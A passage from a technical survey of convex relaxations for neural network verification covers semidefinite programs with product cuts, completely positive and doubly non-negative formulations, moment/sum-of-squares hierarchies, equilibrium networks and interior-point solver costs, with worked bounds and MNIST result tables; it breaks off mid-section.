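Batten and colleagues add the upper edge of each neuron's triangle relaxation to the semidefinite program. This removes the slack that the Shor relaxation leaves on single neurons. With $x_1$ in $[0.8,2.8]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, where both neurons are nearly always active, the added constraints lower the bound on the two-neuron output from 5.773 to 5.7, compared with a true maximum of 5.6.

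In the original box, the edge does not tighten the relaxation, because it allows each neuron an output of up to 1.5 at the relaxed optimum, where the neurons output only 1.207.

On an MNIST network with six layers, 200 neurons in each hidden layer and ℓ∞ radius 0.015, the combined program verified 92% of images and the linear program 30%. Of two tighter linear methods, kPoly, which relaxes several neurons jointly, verified 57.4%, and OptC2V, which relaxes one neuron at a time but accounts for its separate inputs, verified 60.1%. With nine layers, the combined program verified 42%, less than kPoly at 50.6% and OptC2V at 52.8%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the edge, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for the plain semidefinite program on these networks.

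### Products of linear constraints

The reformulation-linearisation technique multiplies two valid linear inequalities and replaces each product of variables by its entry in the lifted matrix. From $x\ge l$ and $z\le u$, for example, we get $(x-l)(u-z)\ge0$, which becomes

$$u\,P[x]-P[xz]-l\,u+l\,P[z]\ge0 .$$

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), trace much of the relaxation gap to the products of variables. Positive semidefiniteness requires the matrix of products to be at least $\tilde x\tilde x^\top$, but nothing limits how much larger it can be. They limit the matrix's entries with cuts formed by multiplying the bounds on a neuron by the bounds on the previous layer's values, and by multiplying the inequality for the triangle's upper edge for one neuron by the output of another.

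Some products are useless because the program already implies them. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* proves this for the square of $z_i-a_i$, so adding that cut only costs time. Lan and colleagues go further and state that positive semidefiniteness implies all the products $(z_i-a_i)(z_j-a_j)\ge0$. This is true when $i=j$ and false otherwise. At the relaxed optimum of the two-neuron network,

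$$\vec r_1\cdot\vec r_2=\frac{1-\sqrt2}{2}\approx-0.207 .$$

The point satisfies every cut that Lan and colleagues kept, so with those cuts the bound remains 2.414. The product that they dropped as redundant excludes it. Adding $P[r_1r_2]\ge0$ lowers the bound to $4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$, and the following equation proves it, with $\lambda=\sqrt3/2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac4{\sqrt3}-z_1-z_2=\;&\lambda(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac\lambda3(1-x_2^2)+\lambda z_1(a_1-z_1)+\lambda z_2(a_2-z_2)\\
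&+\lambda r_1r_2+\tfrac\lambda4\big(z_1+z_2-\tfrac4{\sqrt3}\big)^2+\tfrac{3\lambda}4\big(z_1-z_2-\tfrac43x_2\big)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

DeepSDP's pair constraint did not help on this network because it limits only $P[z_1r_2]+P[z_2r_1]$ and says nothing about $r_1r_2$.

### Choosing which products to add

The number of products grows quickly. For two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons, Lan and colleagues count 49,800 non-redundant cuts. They discard the cuts within a single layer, because the weights can't be used to tell which of them matter. That leaves 30,000 between the layers.

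For each neuron, the method ranks the previous layer's values by the size of their weights, on the reasoning that a larger weight gives a value's cuts more influence on the neuron's output. It adds the cuts for the top 10%, solves the program, and goes on to the top 20% if the bound is still negative. Each round keeps the earlier cuts, so the bound can never get worse. In the paper's example, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1-x_2+0.1)$, the cuts that involve $x_2$ alone give nearly the same feasible region as all of the cuts.

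They tested this on random networks with two inputs, 15 neurons per hidden layer and four to ten hidden layers. The first 20% of the cuts gave most of the tightening, and adding more increased solving time faster than it improved the bound. The cuts helped more in deeper networks.

The MNIST experiments used the first 100 test images and at most 20% of the cuts. The next table compares the semidefinite program that contains only the triangle's edge with the one that also contains products. "Crude" means intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, and "tight" means bounds from a symbolic method that tracks dependence on the input. The times are solver seconds per image with the crude bounds, estimated from five images.

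| Network | PGD limit | Edge only, crude / tight | With products, crude / tight | Seconds, edge / products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers 200-100-50, PGD-trained | 94% | 80% / 91% | 88% / 94% | 2,164 / 3,622 |
| One hidden layer, gradient penalty | 84% | 80% / 84% | 84% / 84% | 4,373 / 11,141 |
| One hidden layer, linear relaxation | 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 145 / 159 |
| Six layers, 100 neurons each | 91% | 60% / 75% | 82% / 90% | 1,900 / 3,297 |
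| Nine layers, 100 neurons each | 86% | 22% / 35% | 56% / 70% | 7,119 / 10,800 |

The product constraints help most where the triangle's edge leaves many images undecided. On the six-layer network, they raise the share of images verified by 22 percentage points when the intermediate bounds are crude, while tightening those bounds alone raises it by 15. With both, 1% of images stay undecided. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses bound propagation, verified 69.9% of images on the six-layer network and 62.0% on the nine-layer one.

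On the network in the first row, the 2018 semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues verified 82% of images, and Batten and colleagues reported 91% after adding the triangle's edge. With crude bounds, Lan and colleagues found only 80% for the program with the edge, so most of the gain from 82% to 91% seems to come from better intermediate bounds rather than from the edge.

Lan and colleagues also report a jump from 0% to 82% of images verified on a network with layers of 1,024 neurons, trained for robustness at radius 0.1. This result is hard to interpret because their table shows 0% for the linear program with interval-arithmetic bounds but 80% for interval arithmetic by itself. The linear program implies every interval it starts from, so it can't verify fewer images on the same test. The zeros must come from the solver or the set-up, so the fair comparison is 82%, at 5,883 seconds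 per image, against 80% for interval arithmetic.

Later work adds other kinds of constraints. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) add a nonlinear constraint. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combine branching with linear constraints derived from eigenvectors in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*.

### An exact convex formulation

Adding cuts one family at a time raises the question of what a complete set would look like. Brown and colleagues give an answer. They first rewrite the network so that every variable is non-negative. Each neuron becomes a pair $z,r\ge0$ with

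$$z-r=Wz_{\text{prev}}+b,\qquad zr=0,$$

where $z_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's output. The inputs split in the same way, and each inequality that describes the input set gets a non-negative slack variable that turns it into an equation.

Collect all these variables in a vector $q\ge0$, and write each linear equation as $g^\top q=h$. The program is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_P\;\;&c^\top P[z^L]+c_0\\
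\text{subject to}\;\;&g^\top P[q]=h,\quad g^\top P[qq^\top]g=h^2\quad\text{for every equation},\\
&P[z_ir_i]=0\quad\text{for every neuron and input},\\
&P[1]=1,\quad P\text{ completely positive}.
\end{aligned}$$

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ in which every $v$ has only non-negative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of matrices $vv^\top$, but the vectors may have negative entries.

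Brown and colleagues prove that this program has the same optimum as the original verification problem. A completely positive matrix represents a random mixture of states in which every variable is non-negative. Each state satisfies every linear equation, because the program imposes both the equation and its square, as DeepSDP does for always-active neurons. The product $z_ir_i$ is non-negative in every state and averages zero, so it is zero in every state. Each state is therefore a real run of the network, and the average output of real runs can't be lower than the smallest output.

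The remaining technical gap is that the sum may include vectors whose constant entry is zero, which are not states. These vectors must satisfy the equations with every $h$ replaced by zero. Since the input set is bounded, their input part must then be zero, and the ReLU equations force every hidden value to be zero too.

The result applies a theorem that Samuel Burer proved in 2009 for non-convex quadratic programs. *Globally Solving Concave Quadratic Programs via Doubly Nonnegative Relaxation* (2023) uses the same pairing of linear and squared equations for concave quadratic programs in general.

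The program is convex, with a linear objective and linear constraints apart from the requirement that $P$ be completely positive, but that requirement makes it as hard as verification itself. A dual proof replaces the positive semidefinite matrix of the S-procedure with a copositive one, meaning a matrix $R$ with $v^\top Rv\ge0$ for every non-negative $v$. This suffices because the variables in a real run are all non-negative. But checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, as *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) notes, so even checking a finished proof can be intractable.

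### Why the constraints count as minimal

Brown and colleagues call their formulation minimal because it no longer represents the network correctly if any constraint is removed. Without the squared layer equations, a neuron matches its input only on average. Without the squared input equations, states outside the input set can average to a point inside it. Without $zr=0$, we can raise $z$ and $r$ by the same amount without changing $z-r$, so the output can take almost any value.

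Intermediate bounds and the triangle's edge follow from the other constraints in the exact program, so they matter only after we weaken the condition on $P$. Brown and colleagues call them strengthening constraints.

Their framework also covers the product cuts. If each linear inequality has its own slack variable and pair of equations, the product of two inequalities is the product of two slacks, which is one entry of $P$. Requiring every entry of $P$ to be non-negative therefore imposes all such products.

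### The doubly non-negative relaxation

A tractable version keeps only two consequences of complete positivity, that $P\succeq0$ and that every entry of $P$ is non-negative. Matrices with both properties are called doubly non-negative. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) describe this as the tractable relaxation of the completely positive program that needs the least computation. Its dual proofs use the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise non-negative one. Any such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite solver can search for it. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) makes the same substitution to bound the gain of feedback systems.

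A doubly non-negative matrix with at most four rows is always completely positive, but a larger one may not be. When it is not, the states in the mixture may contain negative values, as long as every product of two variables has a non-negative average. A ReLU equation can again fail in one state if an opposite error in another state offsets it.

For a single neuron the relaxation makes the triangle's edge unnecessary. With inputs in $[-1,3]$,

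$$\tfrac34(x+1)-z=\tfrac1{16}(4z-3x-3)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)\,r+\tfrac1{16}(x+1)(3-x)+z(x-z) .$$

The left side is the distance from $z$ to the triangle's upper edge. The only new ingredient on the right is the product $(x+1)r$.

On the two-neuron network, the non-negative variables are $1\pm x_1$, $1\pm x_2$, $z_1$, $z_2$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The inputs need no splitting because the distances to the sides of the box are already non-negative. For any $\lambda>0$,

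$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda-1+\tfrac5{2\lambda}-z_1-z_2=\;&\tfrac\lambda2(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac\lambda2\big(1-\tfrac1\lambda\big)^2(1-x_2^2)\\
&+\lambda z_1(a_1-z_1)+\lambda z_2(a_2-z_2)+(1+x_2)r_1+(1-x_2)r_2\\
&+\tfrac\lambda2\big(z_1+z_2-x_1-\tfrac2\lambda\big)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\big(z_1-z_2-(1+\tfrac1\lambda)x_2\big)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{10}/2$ gives the best bound, $\sqrt{10}-1\approx2.162$, which is the optimum of the relaxation. The products that matter here multiply a neuron's negative part by an input's distance from its limit, and Lan and colleagues' cuts don't include them.

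| Constraints added to the Shor relaxation | Bound on $z_1+z_2$ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.414 |
| Triangle's upper edge | 2.414 |
| Lan and colleagues' products | 2.414 |
| $r_1r_2\ge0$ | 2.309 |
| All products of the non-negative variables | 2.162 |
| True maximum | 2 |

So the doubly non-negative relaxation removes about 60% of the remaining gap and is still not exact, even with two neurons in one layer.

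The relaxation can be exact on deeper networks. Brown and colleagues built a network with three hidden layers whose output reaches its minimum of $-2$ at all four corners of the input square. Their solver returned $-2.0002$, and the solution was a mixture of the four corners. This solution has rank four, so Zhang's rank-one test from 2020 would not have shown that it was exact. A completely positive solution is exact whatever its rank, so Brown and colleagues suggest proving exactness by searching for a non-negative factorisation of the solution.

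In this form, the MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons has 2,268 non-negative variables, which give about 2.57 million pairwise products. The semidefinite matrix can stay at 1,135 rows, because the extra variables are linear functions of the inputs and hidden values. But the program is still too large for interior-point methods at practical scale, according to Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, who develop a low-rank alternative.

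### Tests on small random networks

Brown and colleagues compared the relaxations on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew the weights uniformly between $-1$ and 1, let each input range over $[-1,0.1]$, and computed the true minimum with an exact mixed-integer solver.

The doubly non-negative relaxation was usually the tightest and often exact. DeepSDP and the program from Batten et al. were exact on some networks, but the 2018 program never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than the doubly non-negative relaxation's. The paper gives no running times and tests no trained networks, so it shows tightness only at a very small scale.

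The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. To place the 2018 program in their framework, Brown and colleagues give $r$ its own row in the matrix and keep only the linear layer equation, without its square. The rewritten program is weaker than the original, although they call the two equivalent. For a neuron with input in $[-1,1]$ and average input fixed at 0, the original program allows an output of at most 0.5. The rewritten one allows an output of 0.9, with $\vec z=(0.9,\,0.3)$ and $\vec r=(0.9,\,-2.7)$, which are perpendicular. The original excludes this point because it requires $\vec r=\vec z-\vec x$. They rewrite DeepSDP in the same way. If the experiments solved the rewritten programs, the reported gaps for the older methods are too large.

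They also removed constraints from the doubly non-negative program one family at a time:

- Dropping the non-negativity of the products gave relative errors between 243 and 51,000.
- Dropping the squared layer equations gave errors between 63 and 40,000.
- Dropping the linear input equations had the smallest effect, and the relaxation sometimes stayed exact.

In this formulation, dropping non-negativity also removes the limit on the length of the input vectors, because the interval constraint $(x-l)(u-x)\ge0$ is a product of two slacks. The hidden values can then grow without bound, so the first result doesn't measure what non-negativity adds to the Shor relaxation. The Shor relaxation keeps the length limit as a separate constraint, and its gap on the two-neuron network is 0.414, compared with 0.162.

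## Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies

The S-procedure proves a bound by adding constraints with constant weights. A stronger proof lets the weights change with the state of the network. For the neuron $z=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,3]$, the S-procedure proved only $z-\tfrac34x\le0.875$, while the true limit is 0.75. Its proof puts a weight of $\tfrac18$ on the interval constraint $(x+1)(3-x)\ge0$, but an exact proof needs a weight of $\tfrac3{16}$ at $x=-1$ and $\tfrac1{16}$ at $x=3$. A quadratic weight can do both. With $r=z-x$, the following equation holds whenever $zr=0$:

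$$48\big(\tfrac34(x+1)-z\big)=(9-5z+z^2)(x+1)(3-x)+\big(3-3r-\tfrac52z+\tfrac12z^2\big)^2+\tfrac34z^2(3-z)^2 .$$

The weight $9-5z+z^2=(z-\tfrac52)^2+\tfrac{11}4$ is always positive, so the right-hand side is non-negative on the neuron's graph. This proves the inequality for the triangle's upper edge without adding it as a constraint.

### Sums of squares as proofs

Verification is a polynomial optimisation problem, because the ReLU conditions and the input set are polynomial equations and inequalities. Let $v$ contain all $n$ inputs and hidden values, let $g_i(v)\ge0$ be the inequalities and let $h_j(v)=0$ be the equations. To prove that $f(v)\le d$, we look for polynomials that satisfy

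$$d-f=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_i\,g_i+\sum_jt_j\,h_j ,$$

where $\sigma_0$ and every $\sigma_i$ are sums of squares of polynomials, and the $t_j$ can be any polynomials. On a real run of the network, the last sum is zero and everything else on the right is non-negative. This is Putinar's certificate. At level $k$ of the hierarchy, every term on the right has degree at most $2k$.

A semidefinite solver can search for such proofs. If $m(v)$ lists all products of variables up to degree $k$, a polynomial of degree $2k$ is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m(v)^\top Q\,m(v)$ for some $Q\succeq0$. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in $Q$.

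Every sum-of-squares polynomial is non-negative, but the converse is false. Newton and Papachristodoulou give the standard counterexample, the Motzkin polynomial, in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022). One form of it is $x^4y^2+x^2y^4-3x^2y^2+1$.

At level one, $\sigma_0$ is a sum of squares of linear functions, and the weights $\sigma_i$ and $t_j$ are constants because the constraints have degree at most two. This is the S-procedure, so the first level is the dual of the Shor relaxation.

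### Moments

Pablo Parrilo developed the sum-of-squares approach around 2000. Jean-Bernard Lasserre developed its dual at about the same time. His moment relaxation extends the lifted matrix with higher products. For the two-neuron network at level two, the rows of the moment matrix correspond to the 15 monomials

$$1,\;x_1,\;x_2,\;z_1,\;z_2,\;x_1^2,\;x_1x_2,\;\dots,\;z_2^2 .$$

Each entry of the moment matrix stands for the average of the product of its row and column monomials under a probability distribution over states. Entries with the same product must be equal, so $(x_1x_2)(z_1z_2)$ and $(x_1z_1)(x_2z_2)$ have the same value. The matrix must be positive semidefinite. Each inequality $g\ge0$ adds a smaller positive semidefinite matrix, whose entries are the averages of $g$ times products of two monomials of lower degree. For each equation $h=0$, the average of $h$ times any polynomial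 of degree at most two must be zero.

At level one, the smaller matrices shrink to single numbers, so each constraint has to hold only on average. The relaxed optimum of 2.414 depends on this, because the first neuron violates its ReLU equation by $-0.5$ at input $(1,1)$ and by $+0.5$ at $(1,-1)$. Level two also requires the average of $x_2z_1(z_1-x_1-x_2)$ to be zero. At the relaxed optimum this average is $-0.5$, because $x_2$ changes sign together with the violation. No other solution of the Shor relaxation reaches 2.414, so the level-two bound is strictly lower.

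At higher levels, "average" is only an analogy, because a matrix can satisfy all the level-two conditions without being the moment matrix of any random vector. This is another reason a gap can remain.

### When the bounds converge

*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) states the theorem that the bounds converge to the true optimum as the level grows if the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition. The condition requires a number $M$ for which $M-\lVert v\rVert_2^2$ has a certificate of the form above. If the feasible set is bounded, adding the redundant constraint $M-\lVert v\rVert_2^2\ge0$ with a large enough $M$ always satisfies the condition.

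A ReLU network with inputs in a box or ball meets the condition without this extra constraint. If a neuron has input $a$, then $a=z-r$ and $zr=0$, so $a^2=z^2+r^2$. For the two-neuron network this gives

$$6-x_1^2-x_2^2-z_1^2-z_2^2=r_1^2+r_2^2+3(1-x_1^2)+3(1-x_2^2),$$

up to multiples of the ReLU equations. The same argument bounds each later layer in terms of the one before.

Chen and colleagues add that a finite level is exact for generic problems, meaning almost all choices of coefficients. ReLU networks can be exceptions. In the two-neuron network, no certificate of any degree proves that the output is at most 2. At the optimal input $(1,1)$, $z_1=2$ and $z_2=0$. If we raise only $z_2$, to a small $\epsilon>0$, all the inequalities still hold and only the second neuron's ReLU equation fails, with $z_2(z_2-x_1+x_2)=\epsilon^2$. The left side of the certificate becomes $-\epsilon$, but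 the right side is at least $t\epsilon^2$, where $t$ is the value of that equation's multiplier. This is impossible for small $\epsilon$ because $t$ stays bounded.

The same calculation shows that a proof of the bound $2+\delta$ needs a multiplier of size at least $1/(4\delta)$ at the point $z_2=2\delta$, so the required size grows as the bound approaches 2. Proving 2.01 needs a multiplier of size at least 25. The certificate for the doubly non-negative bound of 2.162 uses 1.58, slightly above the required 1.54.

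Two linear constraints remove the problem. Since $x_1\le1$, the network satisfies $z_1\le1+x_2$ and $z_2\le1-x_2$, and adding them gives $z_1+z_2\le2$. Linear relaxations that treat a neuron's inputs separately include constraints like these. Adding such constraints can therefore be a better way to close a gap than raising the level of the hierarchy.

### The size of level two

With $n$ variables, the moment matrix at level $k$ has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows, or $(n+2)(n+1)/2$ at level two. The program has one unknown for each distinct moment, which gives $\binom{n+4}{4}$ unknowns at level two.

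| Network | Variables | Rows, level one | Rows, level two | Moments, level two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 4 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| MNIST, hidden layers 200-100-50 | 1,134 | 1,135 | 644,680 | about 70 billion |

Storing even half of one matrix of the larger size takes about 1.7 terabytes in double precision. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) reports that the interior-point solver Mosek handles matrices with fewer than about 5,000 rows. That would limit a full second level to at most 98 variables, and the number of moments lowers the practical limit further.

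### Using the layers to split the problem

Correlative sparsity uses the fact that most pairs of variables in a network never appear in the same constraint. We represent the variables as vertices of a graph and connect two if they share a constraint or a monomial in the objective. We then add edges where necessary to make the graph chordal and build a separate moment matrix for each maximal group of mutually connected variables. A theorem on chordal matrices justifies this splitting. The groups must have the running intersection property, meaning that they can be ordered so that the overlap of each group with all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier group. Under this condition, the sparse hierarchy still converges to the true optimum.

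In the two-neuron network the groups are $\{x_1,x_2,z_1\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2,z_2\}$, so two matrices with 10 rows replace one with 15. In a deeper network, Newton and Papachristodoulou use one group for each pair of neighbouring layers. They leave out DeepSDP's slope constraints between neurons in distant layers, because these would connect the groups. The width of the layers then determines how much computation is needed. For the MNIST network above, the first group contains 984 variables, so its level-two matrix still has 485,605 rows.

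Term sparsity drops monomials that seem unnecessary. This makes the matrices smaller but can loosen the bound.

Their experiments used random networks with Gaussian weights, increasing the network size until solving took more than 1,000 seconds on a four-core machine. With 100 layers, the version without sparsity passed this limit after two neurons per layer, while the sparse version with the lowest-degree multipliers scaled better than DeepSDP. Those multipliers gave the same accuracy as DeepSDP, so the improvement at this level was only in speed.

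Quadratic multipliers improved the accuracy. On a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and eight layers of eight neurons, with inputs in $[5,15]$, the output bounds were close to the true values and much tighter than DeepSDP's. Each group has at most 16 variables, so a level-two matrix has at most 153 rows, compared with 2,278 without sparsity. The program took longer to solve than DeepSDP, and at eight neurons per layer it scaled poorly with depth. This is good evidence that a second level can almost close the gap on a deep network, but this one has only 64 hidden neurons and was never trained.

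### Levels between one and two

If the second level is too large, one can add only some of its monomials. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues call this a sublevel hierarchy, which keeps the full level-one matrix and adds small level-two matrices for chosen subsets of variables. The level-two matrix has 15 rows for a subset of four variables and 45 for a subset of eight. The resulting relaxations range from the Shor relaxation, which uses no subsets, to the full second level, which uses the set of all variables.

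No known rule always picks the best subsets. Chen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two MAX-CUT problems, and random selection gave the best bound most often. Their larger MAX-CUT tests are relevant because any MAX-CUT problem can be written as a ReLU verification problem. The table shows upper bounds on the best cut and the computation times for the Shor relaxation and for subsets of eight.

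| Graph | Vertices | Pairs joined | Best known cut | Shor | Subsets of 4 | Subsets of 8 | Seconds, Shor / subsets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G11 | 800 | 0.25% | 564 | 629.2 | 581.3 | 564.6 | 4 / 37 |
| G32 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,398 | 1,567.6 | 1,433.4 | 1,415.9 | 622 / 628 |
| w09_100 | 100 | 90% | 2,121 | 2,500.3 | 2,478.2 | 2,422.8 | 124 / 452 |

The small matrices removed 99% and 89% of the gap on the sparse graphs, but 20% on the dense graph. Fully connected layers resemble the dense case, since every neuron depends on the whole previous layer. For a network with one hidden layer, each group contains all the inputs and one neuron, and the method adds level-two matrices for that neuron and a few inputs at a time. Chen and colleagues report that this improves on the Shor bound for robustness certification too.

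Some problems need higher monomials from the start. Estimating a network's Lipschitz constant involves the derivative of each ReLU, which polynomials also describe. A number $s$ is a valid slope at input $a$ exactly when

$$s(s-1)\le0,\qquad sa\ge0,\qquad (s-1)a\ge0 .$$

With two hidden layers, the quantity to maximise contains products of three variables, one for the input direction and one slope from each layer. The level-one matrix has no entry for such a product. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020), by the same four authors, adds a level-two matrix with 10 rows for every such triple. A network with 100 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons would need a million of these matrices. Their 2021 paper on equilibrium models describes earlier attempts of this kind as limited to two hidden layers with fewer than a hundred neurons. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*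 (2022) extends the approach to networks with more layers.

In *Tractable hierarchies of convex relaxations for polynomial optimization on the nonnegative orthant*, Mai, Magron and colleagues (2022) let the user limit the matrix size in advance to $s$ rows. They shift the variables so that all are non-negative, replace each one by a square, and multiply $d-f$ by a power of $1+\lVert v\rVert_2^2$. The certificate then uses many small matrices within this limit, and raising the power tightens the bound. With $s=1$ the program is linear but becomes numerically unstable at high powers, so they use larger blocks. On general polynomial problems with up to 1,000 variables, their method took at most 19 seconds and gave better bounds than a sparse standard hierarchy that took about 56,360 seconds.

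They also report better bounds for multi-layer network certification, computed several hundred times faster than with the standard hierarchy. However, their proof of a convergence rate requires a feasible set with non-empty interior. The exact ReLU constraints confine each neuron's input and output to a bent line, which has no interior, so the rate does not apply to these constraints.

The lowest level of Parrilo's related hierarchy for completely positive programs is the doubly non-negative relaxation. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues solve only this level because higher levels need extra variables and constraints.

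### Sigmoid and tanh

ReLU has an exact polynomial description, but the sigmoid and tanh do not, so a verifier has to enclose their graphs in a region that polynomials can describe. For the sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou start from

$$(z-\tfrac12)\big(\tfrac14a+\tfrac12-z\big)\ge0 ,$$

which places the output between the constant $\tfrac12$ and the tangent at zero. At $a=4$ this allows any output from 0.5 to 1.5, while the true value is 0.982. They tighten the region by using two such constraints, one for each side of the point where the curve changes from convex to concave. Each constraint uses a line through the curve's endpoint, which interval arithmetic provides, and a line tangent to the curve. This doubles the number of inequalities.

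For these networks, the bounds converge to the optimum over the enclosing region as the level increases, but this optimum can still be worse than the true one. Closing the remaining gap requires a tighter region.

The sigmoid test network had two inputs, two outputs and ten layers of 50 neurons, and the tanh test network had twelve layers of five neurons. In both cases the bounds were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic, the only baseline. The sigmoid network was a fairly easy test because its output was nearly the same for every input.

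### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network replaces the stack of layers by a single layer whose output feeds back into itself:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz+Ux+u) .$$

Training restricts $W$ so that the symmetric part of $I-W-mI$ is positive semidefinite for some $m>0$, which guarantees exactly one solution $z$ for each input $x$. The ReLU conditions are the same as before, with $a=Wz+Ux+u$. Since there is only one layer, the size of the moment matrix depends on the layer's width and not on the number of iterations needed to compute $z$.

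Chen, Magron and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 87 hidden neurons, for which the lifted matrix has 872 rows. They compared three level-one semidefinite programs. The direct program bounds each margin separately, the ellipsoid program encloses all possible outputs, and the Lipschitz program bounds how fast the output can change anywhere in a large ball. The table shows the share of the first 100 test images that each program certified.

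| Input ball | PGD limit | Direct | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 24% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 82% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a laptop, the direct program took about 1,350 seconds per image, for nine margins at 150 seconds each. The ellipsoid program took about 500 seconds per image. The Lipschitz program took about 1,500 seconds in total, because the same constant applies to every image. At ℓ∞ radius 0.01, the semidefinite program certified 24% of images, while an earlier formula for the Lipschitz constant certified none.

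Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks are much more robust to ℓ2 changes than to ℓ∞ changes, but the radii are not comparable. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image contains points at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from it, 28 times the radius of their ℓ2 ball.

At ℓ∞ radius 0.05, the attack failed on 82% of the images but the direct program certified only 24%, leaving 58% undecided. The paper presents higher levels of the hierarchy as a way to improve such results, but with 871 variables the full second level would need a matrix with 380,628 rows.

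## What the programs cost to solve

The second level of the hierarchy is impractical to solve for most networks, and even the first level, the Shor relaxation, can take hours per image. Most semidefinite results so far come from interior-point methods, which require computation that grows with the cube of the program's size.

### Inside an interior-point step

Take a semidefinite program in standard form, with a matrix variable $X$ of side $n$, $m$ equations $\langle A_j,X\rangle=d_j$ and the dual matrix $S=C-\sum_jy_jA_j$. An interior-point method closes the gap $\langle S,X\rangle$ between the two objectives by following pairs of matrices that have only positive eigenvalues and satisfy

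$$XS=\mu I .$$

On the central path the duality gap is $n\mu$. The solver lowers $\mu$ towards zero, usually in a few dozen steps, updating $X$, $S$ and the multipliers $y$ at each step.

Each correction has two expensive parts. Factorising and multiplying matrices the size of $X$ takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$. Finding the change in $y$ means solving a linear system with one row per constraint. In a common version of the method, the entries of that system are

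$$M_{ij}=\langle A_i,\,XA_jS^{-1}\rangle .$$

The $A_j$ are sparse, because a ReLU constraint involves one neuron and the layer before it. But $X$ and $S^{-1}$ are usually dense, so almost every entry of $M$ is non-zero. The solver has to store $m^2$ entries and needs about $m^3$ operations to factorise $M$. Each inequality also adds a row to $M$, since the solver turns it into an equation with a slack variable.

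The 2018 MNIST network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Each of its 350 neurons needs three ReLU constraints, which makes 1,050. The interval constraints on the 784 inputs and on the first two hidden layers add 1,084, and $P[1]=1$ adds one more. The next table compares this network with one that has the same inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons.

| | 350 hidden neurons | 10,000 hidden neurons |
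|---|---|---|
| Side of the lifted matrix, $n$ | 1,135 | 10,785 |
| Distinct entries | 644,680 | 58 million |
| Constraints, $m$ | 2,135 | about 40,000 |
| $n^3$ | 1.5 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| $m^3$ | 9.7 billion | 64 trillion |
| Memory for $M$ | 36 MB | 13 GB |

These counts assume the solver treats $P$ as the matrix variable. If it treated every distinct entry of $P$ as a separate unknown, the linear system for the smaller network would have 644,680 rows and take 3.3 terabytes.

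### From one program to a test set

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed 25 minutes per image to solve the semidefinite program, five times as long as for the linear program. If that time covers all nine wrong classes, the 1,000 images they tested take 17 days per network, and the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images takes 174 days. If it covers only one class, these figures are nine times larger. Processing images in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

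The larger network in the table needs between 860 and 6,600 times as much work per step, depending on which part of the step dominates. At the 2018 speed, verifying one image would take between 15 and 114 days.

In recent measurements, solve time also grew steeply with network size. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, ran the 2018 program with Mosek on 64 cores. For networks with nine layers, each image took 6,717 seconds (almost two hours) at 100 neurons per layer and 48,817 seconds (more than 13 hours) at 200. Doubling the width multiplied the time by about seven. The solver failed on a network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

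Programs with more constraints run out of memory on smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues ran Mosek on the doubly non-negative relaxation of toy networks with $k$ inputs, $k$ outputs and $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons. The solver ran out of memory at $k=11$, where the network has 121 hidden neurons. Splitting every value into a positive and a negative part gives 286 non-negative variables, which have about 41,000 pairwise products. If each product adds a row to $M$, storing $M$ alone takes 13 GB.

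According to Chiu and colleagues, semidefinite relaxations still take too much computation to be practical above 10,000 neurons, even with better solvers and hardware. Methods for avoiding the cubic growth in computation include splitting the matrix along the layers, first-order solvers that use passes through the network, low-rank factorisation, and linear bounds derived from the relaxation.

### One program for all wrong classes

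Boyer and colleagues attack a different factor, the need for one program per wrong class. They give each wrong class $j$ a variable $\beta_j$ that is 0 or 1, require the $\beta_j$ to add up to 1, and minimise

$$f_y-\sum_{j\ne y}\beta_jf_j ,$$

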